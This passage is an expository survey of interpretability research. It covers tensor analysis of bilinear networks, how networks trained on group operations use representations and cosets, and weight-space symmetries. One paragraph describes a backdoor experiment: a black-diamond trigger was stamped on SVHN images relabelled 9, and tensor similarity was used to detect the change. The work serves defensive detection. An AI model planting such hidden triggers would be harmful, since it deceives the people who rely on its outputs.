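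*Compositionality Unlocks Deep Interpretable Models* (Dooms, Gauderis and colleagues, 2025) presents an algorithm that avoids this growth. It first works from the input to the output, changing the coordinates in each layer to make the layer's directions perpendicular and passing what is left over to the next layer. It then works back from the output, calculating how much each hidden direction contributes to the tensor of the whole network. Finally, it discards the directions that contribute least.

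Dooms and colleagues tested their algorithm on a network with three bilinear layers, trained on SVHN, a collection of photographs of house numbers. It could discard about 70 per cent of the dimensions without reducing accuracy. The standard method, which decomposes each layer separately, put the effective number of dimensions between 83 and 229 at different depths, while their algorithm put it between 2 and 13. Most directions that look important within one layer evidently have little effect on the network as a whole.

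Much of this simplicity came from the first two layers, which were almost linear. Products with the constant 1 made up about 90 per cent of their size. Dooms and colleagues could therefore treat the earlier layers as linear and trace the last layer's eigenvectors back to the pixels, and the results looked like digits. They expect networks with real interactions across several layers to be harder to interpret.

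Memory is another obstacle, since the algorithm stores a full tensor for each layer. In the SVHN network, which has 256 hidden dimensions, each tensor has about 17 million entries. In Llama 3 8B, which has 4,096, each would have about 69 billion and take up 275 gigabytes at 32-bit precision.

### Comparing networks by their tensors

The tensor is also useful for checking whether two networks compute the same function. Swapping w and v in the example above changes the list of weights from (1, 0, 0, 1) to (0, 1, 1, 0), and the cosine similarity between these lists is 0. But the neuron still computes xy, and the symmetric matrix B stays the same.

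Nissen Gonzalez, Albuquerque and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Two Networks the Same?*, extended this comparison to deeper networks, including transformers whose attention also consists of products. They averaged each network's tensor over all orderings of its input indices, then took the cosine similarity of the averaged tensors. The similarity is 1 exactly when one network's function is a positive multiple of the other's. In the version they used, it also reflects how well the two outputs agree on average over random Gaussian inputs. They computed it recursively to avoid writing out the full tensor.

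They used this measure to look for a backdoor, a hidden rule that makes a network misbehave when a trigger appears. Partway through training a bilinear SVHN classifier, they stamped a small black diamond on 10 per cent of the images and labelled those images 9. The network learned to answer 9 for 96 per cent of stamped images, while its accuracy on clean test images stayed at 81 per cent. For each measure, they calculated the average similarity between versions of the network on the same side of the attack, both before it or both after it, and subtracted the average similarity between versions from before and versions from after. A larger difference means the measure shows the attack more clearly.

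| Measure | Difference |
|---|---|
| Outputs on clean images | 0.09 |
| Lists of weights | 0.15 |
| Tensors | 0.24 |
| Tensors, output 9 only | 0.43 |
| Outputs on stamped images | 0.62 |

The tensors showed the change more clearly than clean images did, and also showed which output had changed. Stamped images worked best, but an auditor who doesn't know the trigger can't make them. The auditor would still need a version of the network from before the attack, and the similarity score doesn't reveal the trigger. Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues say their experiments demonstrate detection more thoroughly than they identify the components responsible.

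### When features are not perpendicular

The symmetric matrix determines which function an output computes, but not how to divide that function into meaningful parts. Its eigenvectors are perpendicular by construction, but the features a network has learned may not be.

Suppose an output adds the squares of two features, (a·x)² + (b·x)², where a = (1, 0) and b is a unit vector at 45 degrees to it. The matrix B has eigenvalues of about 1.71 and 0.29. The top eigenvector points at 22.5 degrees, halfway between a and b, and the second is perpendicular to it, so neither a nor b is an eigenvector. If a and b were patterns for two similar strokes, the top eigenvector would be a blend of them.

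We can't determine from the matrix alone that a and b are the right parts, because the sum of the two eigenvector terms is exactly the same function. When two eigenvalues are equal, even the choice of eigenvectors is arbitrary. For example, x² + y² has the same expression in any pair of perpendicular axes. Pearce and colleagues expect the requirement that eigenvectors be perpendicular to cause the most trouble when many eigenvalues are large. They also found single eigenvectors that mixed several patterns, such as 1s with different slants.

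Other outputs can help identify the individual directions. If one output computes (a·x)² + (b·x)² and a second computes (a·x)² − (b·x)², their sum is 2(a·x)², which isolates a. Decomposing the whole tensor at once extends this idea by writing the tensor as a sum of terms that each combine one output direction with two input directions. Such a decomposition can be unique even when the directions aren't perpendicular, but only under certain conditions, and finding one with the fewest terms is computationally intractable in general. The trained weights already give a decomposition with one term per hidden neuron, but there is no reason to expect those terms to be meaningful.

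When Pearce and colleagues had no output directions to start from, they used a simpler method that flattens the tensor into a matrix. For MNIST, its most important output direction separated digits with a strong vertical stroke, such as 1, 4 and 7, from those with a strong horizontal stroke, especially 5. But this method again forces the output directions to be perpendicular.

### Gated layers and the cost of replacing them

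Most current language models use layers that closely resemble bilinear ones, usually SwiGLU, which computes (Wx) ⊙ swish(Vx), where swish(z) is z divided by 1 + e⁻ᶻ. *The Devil is in the Condition Numbers* (2026) lists Llama 3, DeepSeek-V2, Qwen 3 and Kimi K2 among the models that use it. The swish function rules out an exact quadratic form, and the survey *Tensor Methods for Language Models* (2026) confirms that these layers have no corresponding tensor. With ReLU in place of swish, the layer is piecewise quadratic, as *Divine Benevolence is an x²* (2026) points out. Each region then has its own set of symmetric matrices, which brings back the problem of having too many regions.

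One response is to approximate the network with a quadratic polynomial. Belrose and Rigg (2025), in *Converting MLPs into Polynomials in Closed Form*, derived formulas for the closest such polynomial to a network with one hidden layer, assuming Gaussian inputs. For a single neuron max(0, z), where z is standard normal, it is about 0.2 + 0.5z + 0.2z². This accounts for 97 per cent of the variance in the neuron's output, although at z = −3 it gives 0.5 instead of 0.

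For a ReLU network trained on MNIST, Belrose and Rigg's quadratics accounted for more than 95 per cent of the variance on synthetic images that imitate the digits. Since a single untrained neuron can do as well, this figure may reflect the shape of ReLU more than anything the network learned. The method also requires a lot of computation, because an MNIST image has 784 pixels and therefore 307,720 distinct products of two pixels, and an exact fit would require a matrix with about 95 billion entries. Belrose and Rigg instead solved an easier case exactly and adjusted the result by gradient descent.

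The other response is to train models with bilinear layers from the start, which makes sense only if these models perform nearly as well as others. Noam Shazeer's *GLU Variants Improve Transformer* (2020) compared several gated layers in the same transformer. On SuperGLUE, a set of language-understanding tests, the bilinear version averaged 73.81 and SwiGLU 74.56. On the question-answering test SQuAD, the bilinear version scored slightly higher, 83.82 against 83.42.

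Pearce and colleagues compared the losses of six-layer models trained on the children's stories, where lower is better. ReGLU is the version with ReLU.

| Comparison | Bilinear | ReGLU | SwiGLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same amount of data | 1.337 | 1.332 | 1.321 |
| Same training time | 1.337 | 1.337 | 1.336 |

SwiGLU needed 6 per cent less data to reach the bilinear model's loss, but the bilinear layer ran fast enough to offset this. The three-layer image classifiers of Dooms and colleagues lagged further behind, with 85.4 per cent accuracy against 87.3 per cent for a ReLU network. That gap is hard to reconcile with the paper's claim of equal accuracy.

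Logan Riggs tested larger language models in *Tensor-Transformer Variants are Surprisingly Performant*, a 2026 post on LessWrong. At about 500 million parameters, bilinear layers and SwiGLU performed about equally well. Also replacing the attention, which made nearly the whole model polynomial, required about 4 per cent more data. In smaller models the polynomial versions did much worse, which Riggs attributes to settings that others had tuned for ordinary attention at that size. After allowing for differences in speed and parameter count, he estimates that polynomial attention is between 15 per cent worse and 10 per cent better than ordinary attention.

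Further training may also convert an existing model to bilinear layers. The swish function with a parameter β, z/(1 + e^(−βz)), is the usual swish at β = 1 and the linear function z/2 at β = 0. Pearce and colleagues took TinyLlama, a 1.1-billion-parameter model, and gradually lowered β to 0 over 120 million tokens of further training. After another 280 million tokens, the loss was about 0.05 higher than that of a copy trained on the same text with β unchanged, and the gap was still shrinking. They reported only the converted model's loss, so it remains unknown whether its eigenvectors are easier to interpret than its original weights.

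## Group representations in networks trained on group operations

A finite group's irreducible representations, which mathematicians have long known how to list, are the patterns that a network learning to multiply in that group ought to use. No theory provides such a list for a digit classifier, so researchers had to judge by eye whether its eigenvectors made sense. With a group network, they can check which representations appear in the weights, but it has been harder to determine how the network uses them. Two teams trained the same kind of network on the same task and described different algorithms.

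A group is a set with an associative product, an identity element e, and an inverse for every element. The numbers 0 to n − 1 form a group under addition modulo n, called the cyclic group Cₙ. The 120 ways of rearranging five objects form the group S₅, where ab means applying b first and then a. The network is trained to predict ab from a and b. Its inputs are only arbitrary labels for the elements, so it has to learn the group's structure from examples. S₅ has 14,400 pairs, and researchers typically train on 40 per cent of them and test on the rest. These networks often memorise the training pairs early, but their accuracy on the test pairs rises only much later and quite suddenly, which researchers call grokking.

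The standard network has one hidden layer of ReLU neurons. Each neuron adds a number l(a) that depends on the left input to a number r(b) that depends on the right input. It then contributes

u(c) · max(0, l(a) + r(b))

to the score of each possible answer c, and the network chooses the answer with the highest total. A neuron is therefore a set of three functions on the group, l, r and u.

### Modular addition

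In addition modulo 7, the right answer for a = 3 and b = 5 is 1. A network could score each candidate answer c by cos(2πk(a + b − c)/7), where the whole number k is called the frequency.

| c | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| k = 1 | 0.62 | 1 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.90 | −0.22 |
| k = 2 | −0.22 | 1 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.62 | 0.62 | −0.90 |
| k = 3 | −0.90 | 1 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.22 | 0.62 |
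| Sum | −0.5 | 3 | −0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 |

The right answer scores highest at each frequency, but only by 0.38. For addition modulo 113, the lead would be 0.0015. Adding the scores from different frequencies widens the lead because the runners-up differ from one frequency to the next. With all three frequencies, the right answer scores 3 and every other answer scores −0.5.

Frequency k places the number x on a circle at the angle 2πkx/7, so adding numbers means adding angles. The matrix ρₖ(x) that rotates the plane by this angle satisfies

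ρₖ(x)ρₖ(y) = ρₖ(x + y).

A representation of a group assigns an invertible matrix ρ(g) to each element g so that ρ(gh) = ρ(g)ρ(h). It is irreducible if no choice of coordinates splits all its matrices into smaller blocks. The character χ(g) is the trace of ρ(g), the sum of its diagonal entries. A rotation by θ has trace 2 cos θ, so each score in the table is half the character of ρₖ at a + b − c.

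The group Fourier transform of a function f on the group assigns to each irreducible representation ρ the matrix Σ f(g)ρ(g), summed over all elements g. This splits f into one component for each irreducible representation. For a cyclic group, it is the ordinary discrete Fourier transform. For example, a function on the numbers modulo 7 has seven values and splits into a constant and waves of frequency 1, 2 and 3, with two coefficients per wave. S₅ has seven irreducible representations, with matrices of size 1, 1, 4, 4, 5, 5 and 6, and the squares of these sizes add up to 120, the number of elements in S₅. If nearly all of a neuron's function l lies in one component, the neuron specialises in that representation.

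Fourier analysis of trained networks on this task goes back to Nanda and colleagues, who studied a small transformer that adds two numbers, a and b, modulo 113. Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023) recount in *A Toy Model of Universality* that the embeddings contained cosines and sines of a and b at a few frequencies, the hidden neurons contained cosines and sines of a + b, and the score for each output c was a sum of cosines of a + b − c. Such networks have since become a common test case, including for estimating the learning coefficient.

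### An algorithm that multiplies matrices

Chughtai, Chan and Nanda proposed that the same algorithm works for every finite group. The network looks up the matrices ρ(a) and ρ(b), multiplies them to get ρ(ab), and scores each answer c by the trace of ρ(ab)ρ(c⁻¹), which is χ(abc⁻¹). They called this group composition via representations, or GCR.

The right answer always has the highest score. Multiplying any element of a finite group by itself enough times gives the identity, so every eigenvalue of ρ(g) is a root of unity. If ρ(g) is a d × d matrix, its trace is the sum of d of these roots, so it is at most d and equals d only if ρ(g) is the identity matrix. When c = ab, the element abc⁻¹ is the identity, so the score is d. No other answer gets the same score if ρ assigns a different matrix to each element.

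Their main network, which had 128 hidden neurons, learned S₅ and used two of its representations. The sign representation assigns +1 to permutations made of an even number of swaps and −1 to the others. The standard representation consists of 4 × 4 matrices, obtained from the 5 × 5 permutation matrices by discarding the direction (1, 1, 1, 1, 1), which no permutation changes.

The evidence came from several parts of the network:

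| Where they looked | What they found |
|---|---|
| Scores | The two characters account for 84.8% of the variance |
| Input weights | 93.0% standard and 6.95% sign |
| Output weights | 84.5% standard and 9.58% sign |
| Hidden neurons | 119 standard, 7 sign, 2 always off |

When they removed the part of the hidden activations that corresponds to ρ(ab) in the standard representation, the loss rose from about 0.000002 to 7.55, which is higher than the 4.8 from guessing uniformly among the 120 answers. Removing the parts that correspond to ρ(a) and ρ(b) made no difference. Replacing the scores by their two character components reduced the test loss by 70 per cent, so the part of the scores that the characters did not capture was not improving the network's predictions.

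Chughtai and colleagues repeated the analysis on seven groups: C₁₁₃, C₁₁₈, the symmetry groups of regular polygons with 59 and 61 sides, S₅, S₆, and A₅, the group of even permutations of five objects. They trained both a simple feedforward network and a transformer on each group, from four random starts. The weights always concentrated on a few representations, but which ones varied. In 50 runs on S₅, networks usually learned the sign and standard representations, sometimes learned others, and never learned the six-dimensional one. Chughtai and colleagues concluded that networks learn the same algorithm but differ in the representations they use, so examining one network reveals only some of the ways to solve the task.

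They also measured progress during training by keeping only the ρ(ab) part of the hidden activations, which isolates the general solution, or removing it, which isolates memorisation. In the S₅ network, the general solution was already forming well before the test loss fell, so grokking is less sudden than it appears from the test loss.

The multiplication itself remained mostly unexplained. For the sign representation they could write it out, because for s and t equal to ±1,

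|s + t| − |s − t| = 2st,

and two ReLUs make an absolute value. For the standard representation, only 11.3 per cent of the variance of its neurons corresponded to ρ(ab), while 76.7 per cent corresponded to ρ(a) and ρ(b) separately. Chughtai and colleagues did recover the 4 × 4 matrices of ρ(ab) from the activations with almost no error. But they had first projected the activations onto the space that the entries of ρ(ab) span, so the close match is largely built into the method.

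### Cosets instead of matrices

Stander, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, trained 128 networks on S₅ and 100 on S₆, using the same architecture. They looked at histograms of l(a) and r(b) for individual neurons and noticed that each function took only a few distinct values. The group elements that shared a value formed a coset.

A subgroup is a subset that is itself a group, such as the 24 permutations in S₅ that leave 1 in place. Multiplying every element of a subgroup H by a fixed element g gives a coset, written gH or Hg depending on which side g is on. For example, the permutations that send 2 to 1 form a coset of the subgroup that leaves 1 in place. The left cosets of H divide the group into parts of equal size, and so do the right cosets.

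In one of their examples, i is the number to which b sends 5, and j is the number that a sends to 1. The neuron has r(b) = 2i − 6 and l(a) = 6 − 2j, so its input is 2(i − j). This is zero exactly when i = j, which means that ab sends 5 to 1. If the neuron is on, then ab does not send 5 to 1, and the output weights can lower the scores of all permutations that do.

The neuron is on for only 10 of the 25 combinations of i and j, because ReLU also outputs zero when i is less than j. A second neuron with the opposite signs covers those cases, and the pair computes 2|i − j|. Other neurons test whether ab sends 5 to 2, or 4 to 1, and so on. Enough of these tests identify the permutation without multiplying two 4 × 4 matrices.

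To find which subgroup a neuron used, Stander and colleagues tried all 156 subgroups of S₅ and all 1,455 of S₆. For each subgroup, they summed the variances of the neuron's values within its cosets and divided by the total variance. A ratio near zero means the values are nearly constant on each coset. More than 99.2 per cent of neurons had a ratio below 1 for some subgroup, and for the vast majority it was below one in a million. Removing every neuron with a ratio of 1 or more left accuracy unchanged in 126 of the 128 S₅ networks, and the other two scored 98 and 99 per cent.

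They also intervened on the S₅ networks, which normally scored 99.99 per cent:

| Change | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Swap the left and right embeddings | 1% |
| Reverse the sign of l only, or r only | 0% |
| Reverse both signs | 100% |
| Replace ReLU by the absolute value | 100% |

The last change also reduced the average loss from about 2 × 10⁻⁶ to 4 × 10⁻¹³, although the networks had never trained with an absolute value. The coset account, unlike GCR, predicts this reduction, because one neuron with an absolute value can replace a pair of neurons.

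### Why the same measurements fit both accounts

Stander and colleagues did not dispute that the weights concentrate on a few irreducible representations, but they argued that cosets produce this concentration, and their example neuron shows how. Its function l(a) equals 4, 2, 0, −2 or −4, depending on which number a sends to 1. The first row of the permutation matrix of a has a 1 in that number's column and 0s elsewhere, so l(a) is a weighted sum of the row's entries, with these five values as weights. Permutation matrices combine the standard representation with a constant, which drops out because the weights add up to zero. A Fourier analysis would therefore assign l entirely to the standard representation, even though l depends only on which number a sends to 1.

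If a function is 1 on a subgroup H and 0 elsewhere, its Fourier transform at a representation ρ is the sum of ρ(h) over all h in H. This sum is zero unless every ρ(h) fixes some common nonzero vector. For the subgroup of permutations that fix 1, the only irreducible representations with such a vector are the trivial and standard ones. Replacing H with one of its cosets does not change which representations have a nonzero Fourier transform.

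The scores are no more decisive, because a network that counts shared cosets will produce scores that correlate with the character without calculating a trace. The trace of a permutation matrix counts the numbers that the permutation leaves in place, so the standard character of abc⁻¹ equals the number of places where ab and c agree, minus 1. The character is 4 if ab and c agree in all five places and 1 if they agree in two.

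Even the ablations do not distinguish the algorithms. The scores are a linear function of the hidden activations. If the scores contain χ(abc⁻¹), then as functions of a and b they contain entries of ρ(ab), so the hidden layer must already contain those entries. Removing the entries therefore destroys the scores, however the neurons computed the entries.

The histograms are better evidence, because GCR does not require neurons to be constant on cosets. The output weights support the same conclusion. Neurons that used the same coset had output weights with an average correlation of 0.81. For neurons that used different subgroups of the same type, the correlation was about zero, even though many of them shared a representation.

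But cosets do not explain everything about the representations. S₅ has 156 subgroups but only seven irreducible representations, and a function that is constant on cosets usually mixes several representations. For example, the ten symmetries of a pentagon form a subgroup of S₅, and the function that is 1 on this subgroup and 0 elsewhere divides almost equally between the two five-dimensional representations. In trained networks, neurons that used this subgroup concentrated on one of the two, and which one varied between runs. Stander and colleagues say they cannot explain why their circuits always end up with a single representation.

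### A circuit with both properties

Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, found structure that both teams had missed. In many of the networks, the matrices of a representation permute a small set of vectors, which they call a ρ-set. For the standard representation of S₅, the smallest ρ-set consists of five evenly spaced vectors in four dimensions, and each permutation rearranges them. A complete circuit has one neuron (or a group of neurons that acts as one) for every ordered pair of vectors u and v from the set. Its functions are

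l(a) = uᵀρ(a)p, r(b) = −pᵀρ(b)v, u's output weight for c = −uᵀρ(c)v,

where the vector p is the same for all pairs.

Since uᵀρ(a) is again a vector from the set, l(a) is the dot product of p with one of the five vectors, so it takes at most five values and is constant on cosets. It is also a combination of entries of ρ(a), so it belongs to a single representation. The example neuron of Stander and colleagues has this form, with dot products 4, 2, 0, −2 and −4. Wu and colleagues prove that only functions on the group of this form have both properties, so each earlier team had described one property of the same functions.

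Adding up all pairs and relabelling the vectors gives the score of c as

−Σ uᵀρ(g)v · max(0, p·u − p·v), where g = a⁻¹cb⁻¹.

The expression depends on the inputs and the answer only through g, which is the identity exactly when c = ab. When g is the identity, ReLU sets the terms with u = v to zero. Those are the terms where uᵀv is largest, so the amount subtracted is smallest.

S₃ is small enough to work through in full. Its two-dimensional representation permutes the corners of an equilateral triangle. If p has dot products 1, 0 and −1 with corners 1, 2 and 3, then only three of the nine pairs have nonzero weights: (1, 2), (1, 3) and (2, 3), with weights 1, 2 and 1. Different corners have dot product −½, so the right answer scores ½(1 + 2 + 1) = 2. If g swaps corners 1 and 2, the dot product for the pair (1, 2) becomes 1 and the score falls to −(1 − 1 − ½) = ½.

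| g | Circuit's score | Character |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | 2 | 2 |
| Swap 1 and 2 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Swap 2 and 3 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Swap 1 and 3 | −1 | 0 |
| Either rotation | −1 | −1 |

The correct answer gets the highest score, and the scores have a correlation of 0.89 with the characters, although the circuit does not compute the characters. Such differences between scores and characters may account for some of the 15 per cent of score variance that characters did not explain in the S₅ network of Chughtai and colleagues.

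The new account also explains why networks learn the standard representation of S₅ more often than its product with the sign representation, which Chughtai and colleagues could not explain. The two representations have matrices of the same size, but the product's smallest ρ-set has ten vectors instead of five, so a complete circuit needs 100 neurons rather than 25, in a network that has 128. Wu and colleagues found that how often networks learned each representation of S₅ followed the size of its smallest ρ-set, not the size of its matrices, an order that neither earlier account predicted.

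### Proving a bound on accuracy

Wu and colleagues doubted that interventions could settle whether the coset account was correct. They repeated the interventions of Stander and colleagues on a network that the account could not describe, and the results changed in the same direction. Successful predictions were therefore only weak support for the account, although a failed one would have been strong evidence against it.

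They preferred to test an explanation by using it to guarantee the network's accuracy. We can find a small network's accuracy by running it on every pair of inputs, but if we understand the network, we should be able to guarantee its accuracy with less computation. Their program takes the trained weights and the explanation, which labels each neuron with a representation and its vectors, and proceeds as follows.

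1. It builds an idealised network that follows the ρ-set circuit exactly.
2. It calculates how far the right answer leads in the idealised network. The lead is the same for every input, because scores depend only on a⁻¹cb⁻¹, so a single run is enough.
3. For each input, it calculates an upper limit on how much the real network's scores can differ from the idealised ones.
4. It counts the inputs for which the lead is greater than this limit. The real network must answer all of them correctly.

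A wrong explanation lowers the bound, because it makes the real and idealised networks differ more, but it cannot produce a false guarantee. For a group with n elements and a network with m neurons, checking every input takes time proportional to mn³, while this program takes time proportional to mn².

All 100 networks trained on S₅ were almost perfectly accurate, but the program guaranteed at least 95 per cent accuracy for 45 of them and gave no guarantee for about half. It took 0.75 seconds on average, compared with 2.20 seconds for checking every pair. A similar program based on cosets guaranteed 0 per cent for all 100 networks. In the coset version, the idealised network scored the right answer above the others by some margin, but the upper bound on its difference from the real network was far larger. GCR does not specify the ReLU step, and Wu and colleagues could not get a useful bound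 from it either.

Many of the failures had one of two visible causes. Either the vector p varied from neuron to neuron, or some pairs of vectors had no neuron. The 55 networks without these faults had an average guarantee of 91.7 per cent. Networks with a varying p also had a higher loss and larger weights, which suggests that training had stopped at a poorer solution. Nobody has yet explained how those networks compute the product, even though all of them have neurons that concentrate on single representations and on cosets.

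This is the clearest separation of the hypotheses so far. A tight bound is strong evidence for an explanation, because a program is very unlikely to get one by luck. But a bound of zero is much weaker evidence against an explanation, because whoever writes the program has to turn an informal idea into inequalities and may make them looser than necessary. Wu and colleagues acknowledge this about their own coset program. The guarantee also has no practical value for S₅, where checking every input takes about two seconds.

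### A common account of modular addition

Exact cosets cannot explain the network that Nanda and colleagues studied. Since 113 is prime, the only subgroups of C₁₁₃ are the whole group and the identity alone, and neither has useful cosets. Transformers also differ in how they perform modular addition. Some add the angles of a and b, which Zhong and colleagues called the clock, while others average the two points on the circle, which they called the pizza.

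McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, propose that all of these networks carry out the same algorithm. They model a neuron as a sum of two waves of the same frequency, one in a and one in b. Such a neuron is active on numbers that are close together when we count in steps of a suitable size. In the table for addition modulo 7, the scores for k = 3 are positive at 3, 1 and 6, which are neighbours when we count in steps of 5. The step is 5 because 3 × 5 leaves remainder 1 when divided by 7. They call such a run an approximate coset. When the frequency shares a factor with the modulus, exact cosets appear. For addition modulo 66, a wave of frequency 11 repeats every six numbers, so it is constant on numbers with the same remainder modulo 6.

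The algorithm then resembles the Chinese remainder theorem, which recovers a number from its remainders. For example, a number below 91 that leaves remainder 3 when divided by 7 and remainder 10 when divided by 13 must be 10. Similarly, in the modulo 7 table, the scores are positive at 0, 1 and 2 for k = 1, at 1, 4 and 5 for k = 2, and at 1, 3 and 6 for k = 3, so only the right answer, 1, is in all three sets.

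A theorem shows that if a network adds cosines at randomly chosen frequencies, the number of frequencies it needs grows only with the logarithm of the modulus. For addition modulo 113, the formula gives six frequencies for a 95 per cent chance that the right answer scores more than 0.6 above every other answer. According to McCracken and colleagues, Nanda and colleagues had found between three and eight. The theorem concerns idealised sums with equal weights, but the number of frequencies in trained networks also grew roughly logarithmically over a wide range of moduli.

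The experiments covered feedforward networks and transformers with one to four layers. Single waves fitted the first-layer neurons very well, and over a wide range of training settings McCracken and colleagues could replace those neurons with the fitted waves and keep 100 per cent accuracy. Later layers of transformers also needed waves in a + b. One-layer networks without trainable embeddings learned every available frequency. Adding a layer or a trainable embedding reduced this to a handful, and McCracken and colleagues do not know why.

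Waves of a single frequency also explain how ReLU can combine two angles without multiplying. Wu and colleagues describe a result of Yip and colleagues for neurons whose phases are spread evenly around the circle. If a, b and c have angles x, y and z, the neurons' total contribution to the score of c is proportional to

|cos((x − y)/2)| · cos(x + y − z).

The second factor is the score we want. The first is a side effect that weakens a frequency's contribution when a and b lie on nearly opposite sides of its circle. For 3 + 5 modulo 7, the first factor equals 0.62, 0.22 and 0.90 for k = 1, 2 and 3, so frequency 2 contributes little. The weighted sum is still 1.75 for the right answer and at most 0.22 for any other. A network that used only frequency 2 would give a weak answer here, which is another reason to use several frequencies.

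How much the common account explains depends on how much the term "approximate coset" rules out. McCracken and colleagues say that every wave-shaped neuron satisfies their central theorem, and that the proof is simple because the definition is so broad. The substantive finding is that the neurons are waves. Fourier analysis had already shown this for smaller networks, and McCracken and colleagues confirm it much more widely. For cyclic groups, an approximate coset is the set where a wave from one irreducible representation is large, so cosets and representations are two ways of describing the same neurons.

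When the modulus was 66, all the architectures preferred frequencies that produce exact cosets, which supports treating cosets as more than a name. But McCracken and colleagues had first expected networks to use the Chinese remainder theorem itself, and they often found only one frequency that produces exact cosets, alongside others that do not.

They conjecture that networks trained on any finite group will use cosets or approximate cosets. Their experiments cover only cyclic groups, and for permutation groups they rely on Stander and colleagues. The symmetry groups of polygons, which Chughtai and colleagues used, would be a natural test because they contain both rotations, which behave like modular addition, and reflections, which do not commute with the rotations. A histogram of each neuron's values would show whether the values are constant on cosets, and a bound like those Wu and colleagues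 calculate would show whether the explanation accounts for the network's accuracy.

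## Which weights compute the same function

We can halve a ReLU neuron's input weights and bias and double its output weights, and the network's scores stay exactly the same. So if one neuron in a group network has input weights twice as large as another's, that alone doesn't show that it matters more, since a different list of weights can compute the same function without that difference. Rescaling doesn't affect the finding that a neuron's values are constant on cosets, because it keeps equal values equal.

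In general, a claim about individual weights describes the computation only if it remains true under every change of weights that does not change the function. To check this, we need a complete list of such changes. It is easy to see that rescaling a neuron and reordering the neurons in a layer belong on the list, but much harder to prove that the list is complete.

The small multiplying network from the first section shows how easily we can overlook one. It computes x₁x₂ as ¼(x₁ + x₂)² − ¼(x₁ − x₂)², so we might say that one hidden neuron adds the inputs and the other subtracts them. But for any nonzero t,

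¼(tx₁ + x₂/t)² − ¼(tx₁ − x₂/t)² = x₁x₂.

With t = 2, the hidden weights are 2, ½, 2 and −½. Rescaling neurons can't turn (1, 1) into (2, ½), so this is a new symmetry. Neither neuron now takes a plain sum or difference of the inputs, so that description depends on the choice of weights. The output weights still have opposite signs, as they do for every choice of weights that computes x₁x₂ with two squaring neurons.

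### Fibres and dimension

The parametrisation map sends each setting of the weights to the function the network computes with those weights. The set of all such functions is called the neuromanifold. The fibre of a function is the set of all weight settings that compute it. Weights are identifiable if every setting in their fibre differs from them only by known symmetries, usually reordering and rescaling neurons.

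For a network with polynomial activation functions, almost all fibres resemble one another, at least over the complex numbers, so we can speak of the generic fibre. The fibre-dimension theorem, which Marchetti and colleagues use to count the degrees of freedom of such networks, then gives

dimension of the neuromanifold = number of weights − dimension of the generic fibre.

The multiplying network has six weights. Its architecture can compute every function ax₁² + bx₁x₂ + cx₂², so the neuromanifold has dimension 3 and the generic fibre has dimension 6 − 3 = 3. Rescaling the two neurons accounts for two of these dimensions, and changing t accounts for the third. Someone who knew only about rescaling could tell from this count that they were missing a symmetry.

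For larger networks, we can rarely see the dimension of the neuromanifold directly, but we can calculate it from the Jacobian. Each row of this matrix contains the partial derivatives of one coefficient of the function with respect to all the weights. The rank is the number of independent directions in which the function moves when we change the weights slightly, and the largest rank at any setting of the weights is the dimension of the neuromanifold. A ReLU network has no single list of coefficients, so we use its outputs on a finite set of inputs instead and take the largest rank over all weights and all such sets.

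### A linear network with a bottleneck

Linear networks have no activation function, so we can work out their fibres, the sets of weights that compute the same function, by hand. For example, a network with four inputs, two hidden units, three outputs and no added constants has a 2 × 4 first weight matrix A and a 3 × 2 second weight matrix B, for a total of 8 + 6 = 14 weights. The network multiplies its input by the 3 × 4 matrix M = BA. M has rank at most 2 because everything passes through two hidden units, and every 3 × 4 matrix of rank at most 2 can be written as such a product.

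For any invertible 2 × 2 matrix T,

(BT⁻¹)(TA) = BA,

so we can replace A by TA and B by BT⁻¹ without changing the function. For generic weights, these replacements make up the whole fibre. T has four free entries, so the fibre has dimension 4 and the neuromanifold has dimension 14 − 4 = 10.

The Jacobian gives the same answer. Let A have rows (1, 0, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0, 0), and let B have rows (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, 0). Small changes dA and dB change M by approximately

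dB·A + B·dA.

The term dB·A puts the six entries of dB into the first two columns of M, and B·dA puts the eight entries of dA into the first two rows. These blocks overlap in the four entries at the top left. So 6 + 8 − 4 = 10 entries of M can change independently, and the rank is 10. The last two entries of the third row can't change. In the overlap, a change in A can cancel a change in B, which gives rise to the fibre.

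If T has rows (1, 1) and (0, 1), the first hidden unit becomes the sum of the original two. Since T can mix the units in any such way, the function doesn't determine what a single hidden unit represents. But M does determine the plane of input directions the hidden layer responds to and the plane of outputs it can produce.

The fibre can be larger when M is not generic. If M is the zero matrix, for example, we can set B to zero and choose all eight entries of A freely, so its fibre has dimension 8 instead of 4. The matrices of rank below 2 are also the singularities of this neuromanifold.

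### What the dimension and degree measure

The degree of a variety indicates how curved it is. It is the number of complex points at which the variety meets a generic flat space of complementary dimension. For example, the 3 × 4 matrices of rank at most 2 form a 10-dimensional variety in a 12-dimensional space. Marchetti and colleagues give a formula for its degree, which is 6, so a generic plane meets the variety in six complex points. When a single polynomial equation defines the variety, its degree is the degree of the polynomial.

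The dimension and degree of the neuromanifold both affect how many examples we need to single out a function. A network with three inputs, two squaring neurons and one output has eight weights and computes xᵀSx, where S is a symmetric 3 × 3 matrix of rank at most 2. S has six independent entries and must satisfy the cubic equation det S = 0, so the neuromanifold has dimension 5 and degree 3.

Each training example is a linear equation in the entries of S. Five generic examples leave a line of possible matrices, which meets the cubic in at most three points, so at most three functions of this architecture fit the data. A sixth example leaves only the correct one. This argument assumes exact data from a function that the network can compute. For the general case, Marchetti and colleagues cite an upper bound on the number of examples that grows roughly linearly with the dimension but only logarithmically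 with the degree. The number of weights does not appear in the bound, because moving along a fibre does not change the function.

### Symmetries by architecture

| Network | Changes that keep the function | Is the list complete? |
|---|---|---|
| Linear, two layers with a bottleneck | Any invertible mixing of the hidden units | Yes, for generic weights |
| σ(z) = zʳ with r sufficiently high | Reordering and rescaling neurons | Yes, for generic weights |
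| σ(z) = tanh z | Reordering neurons and reversing their signs | Yes, for generic weights |
| ReLU | Reordering neurons and rescaling by positive factors | For some weights but not others |

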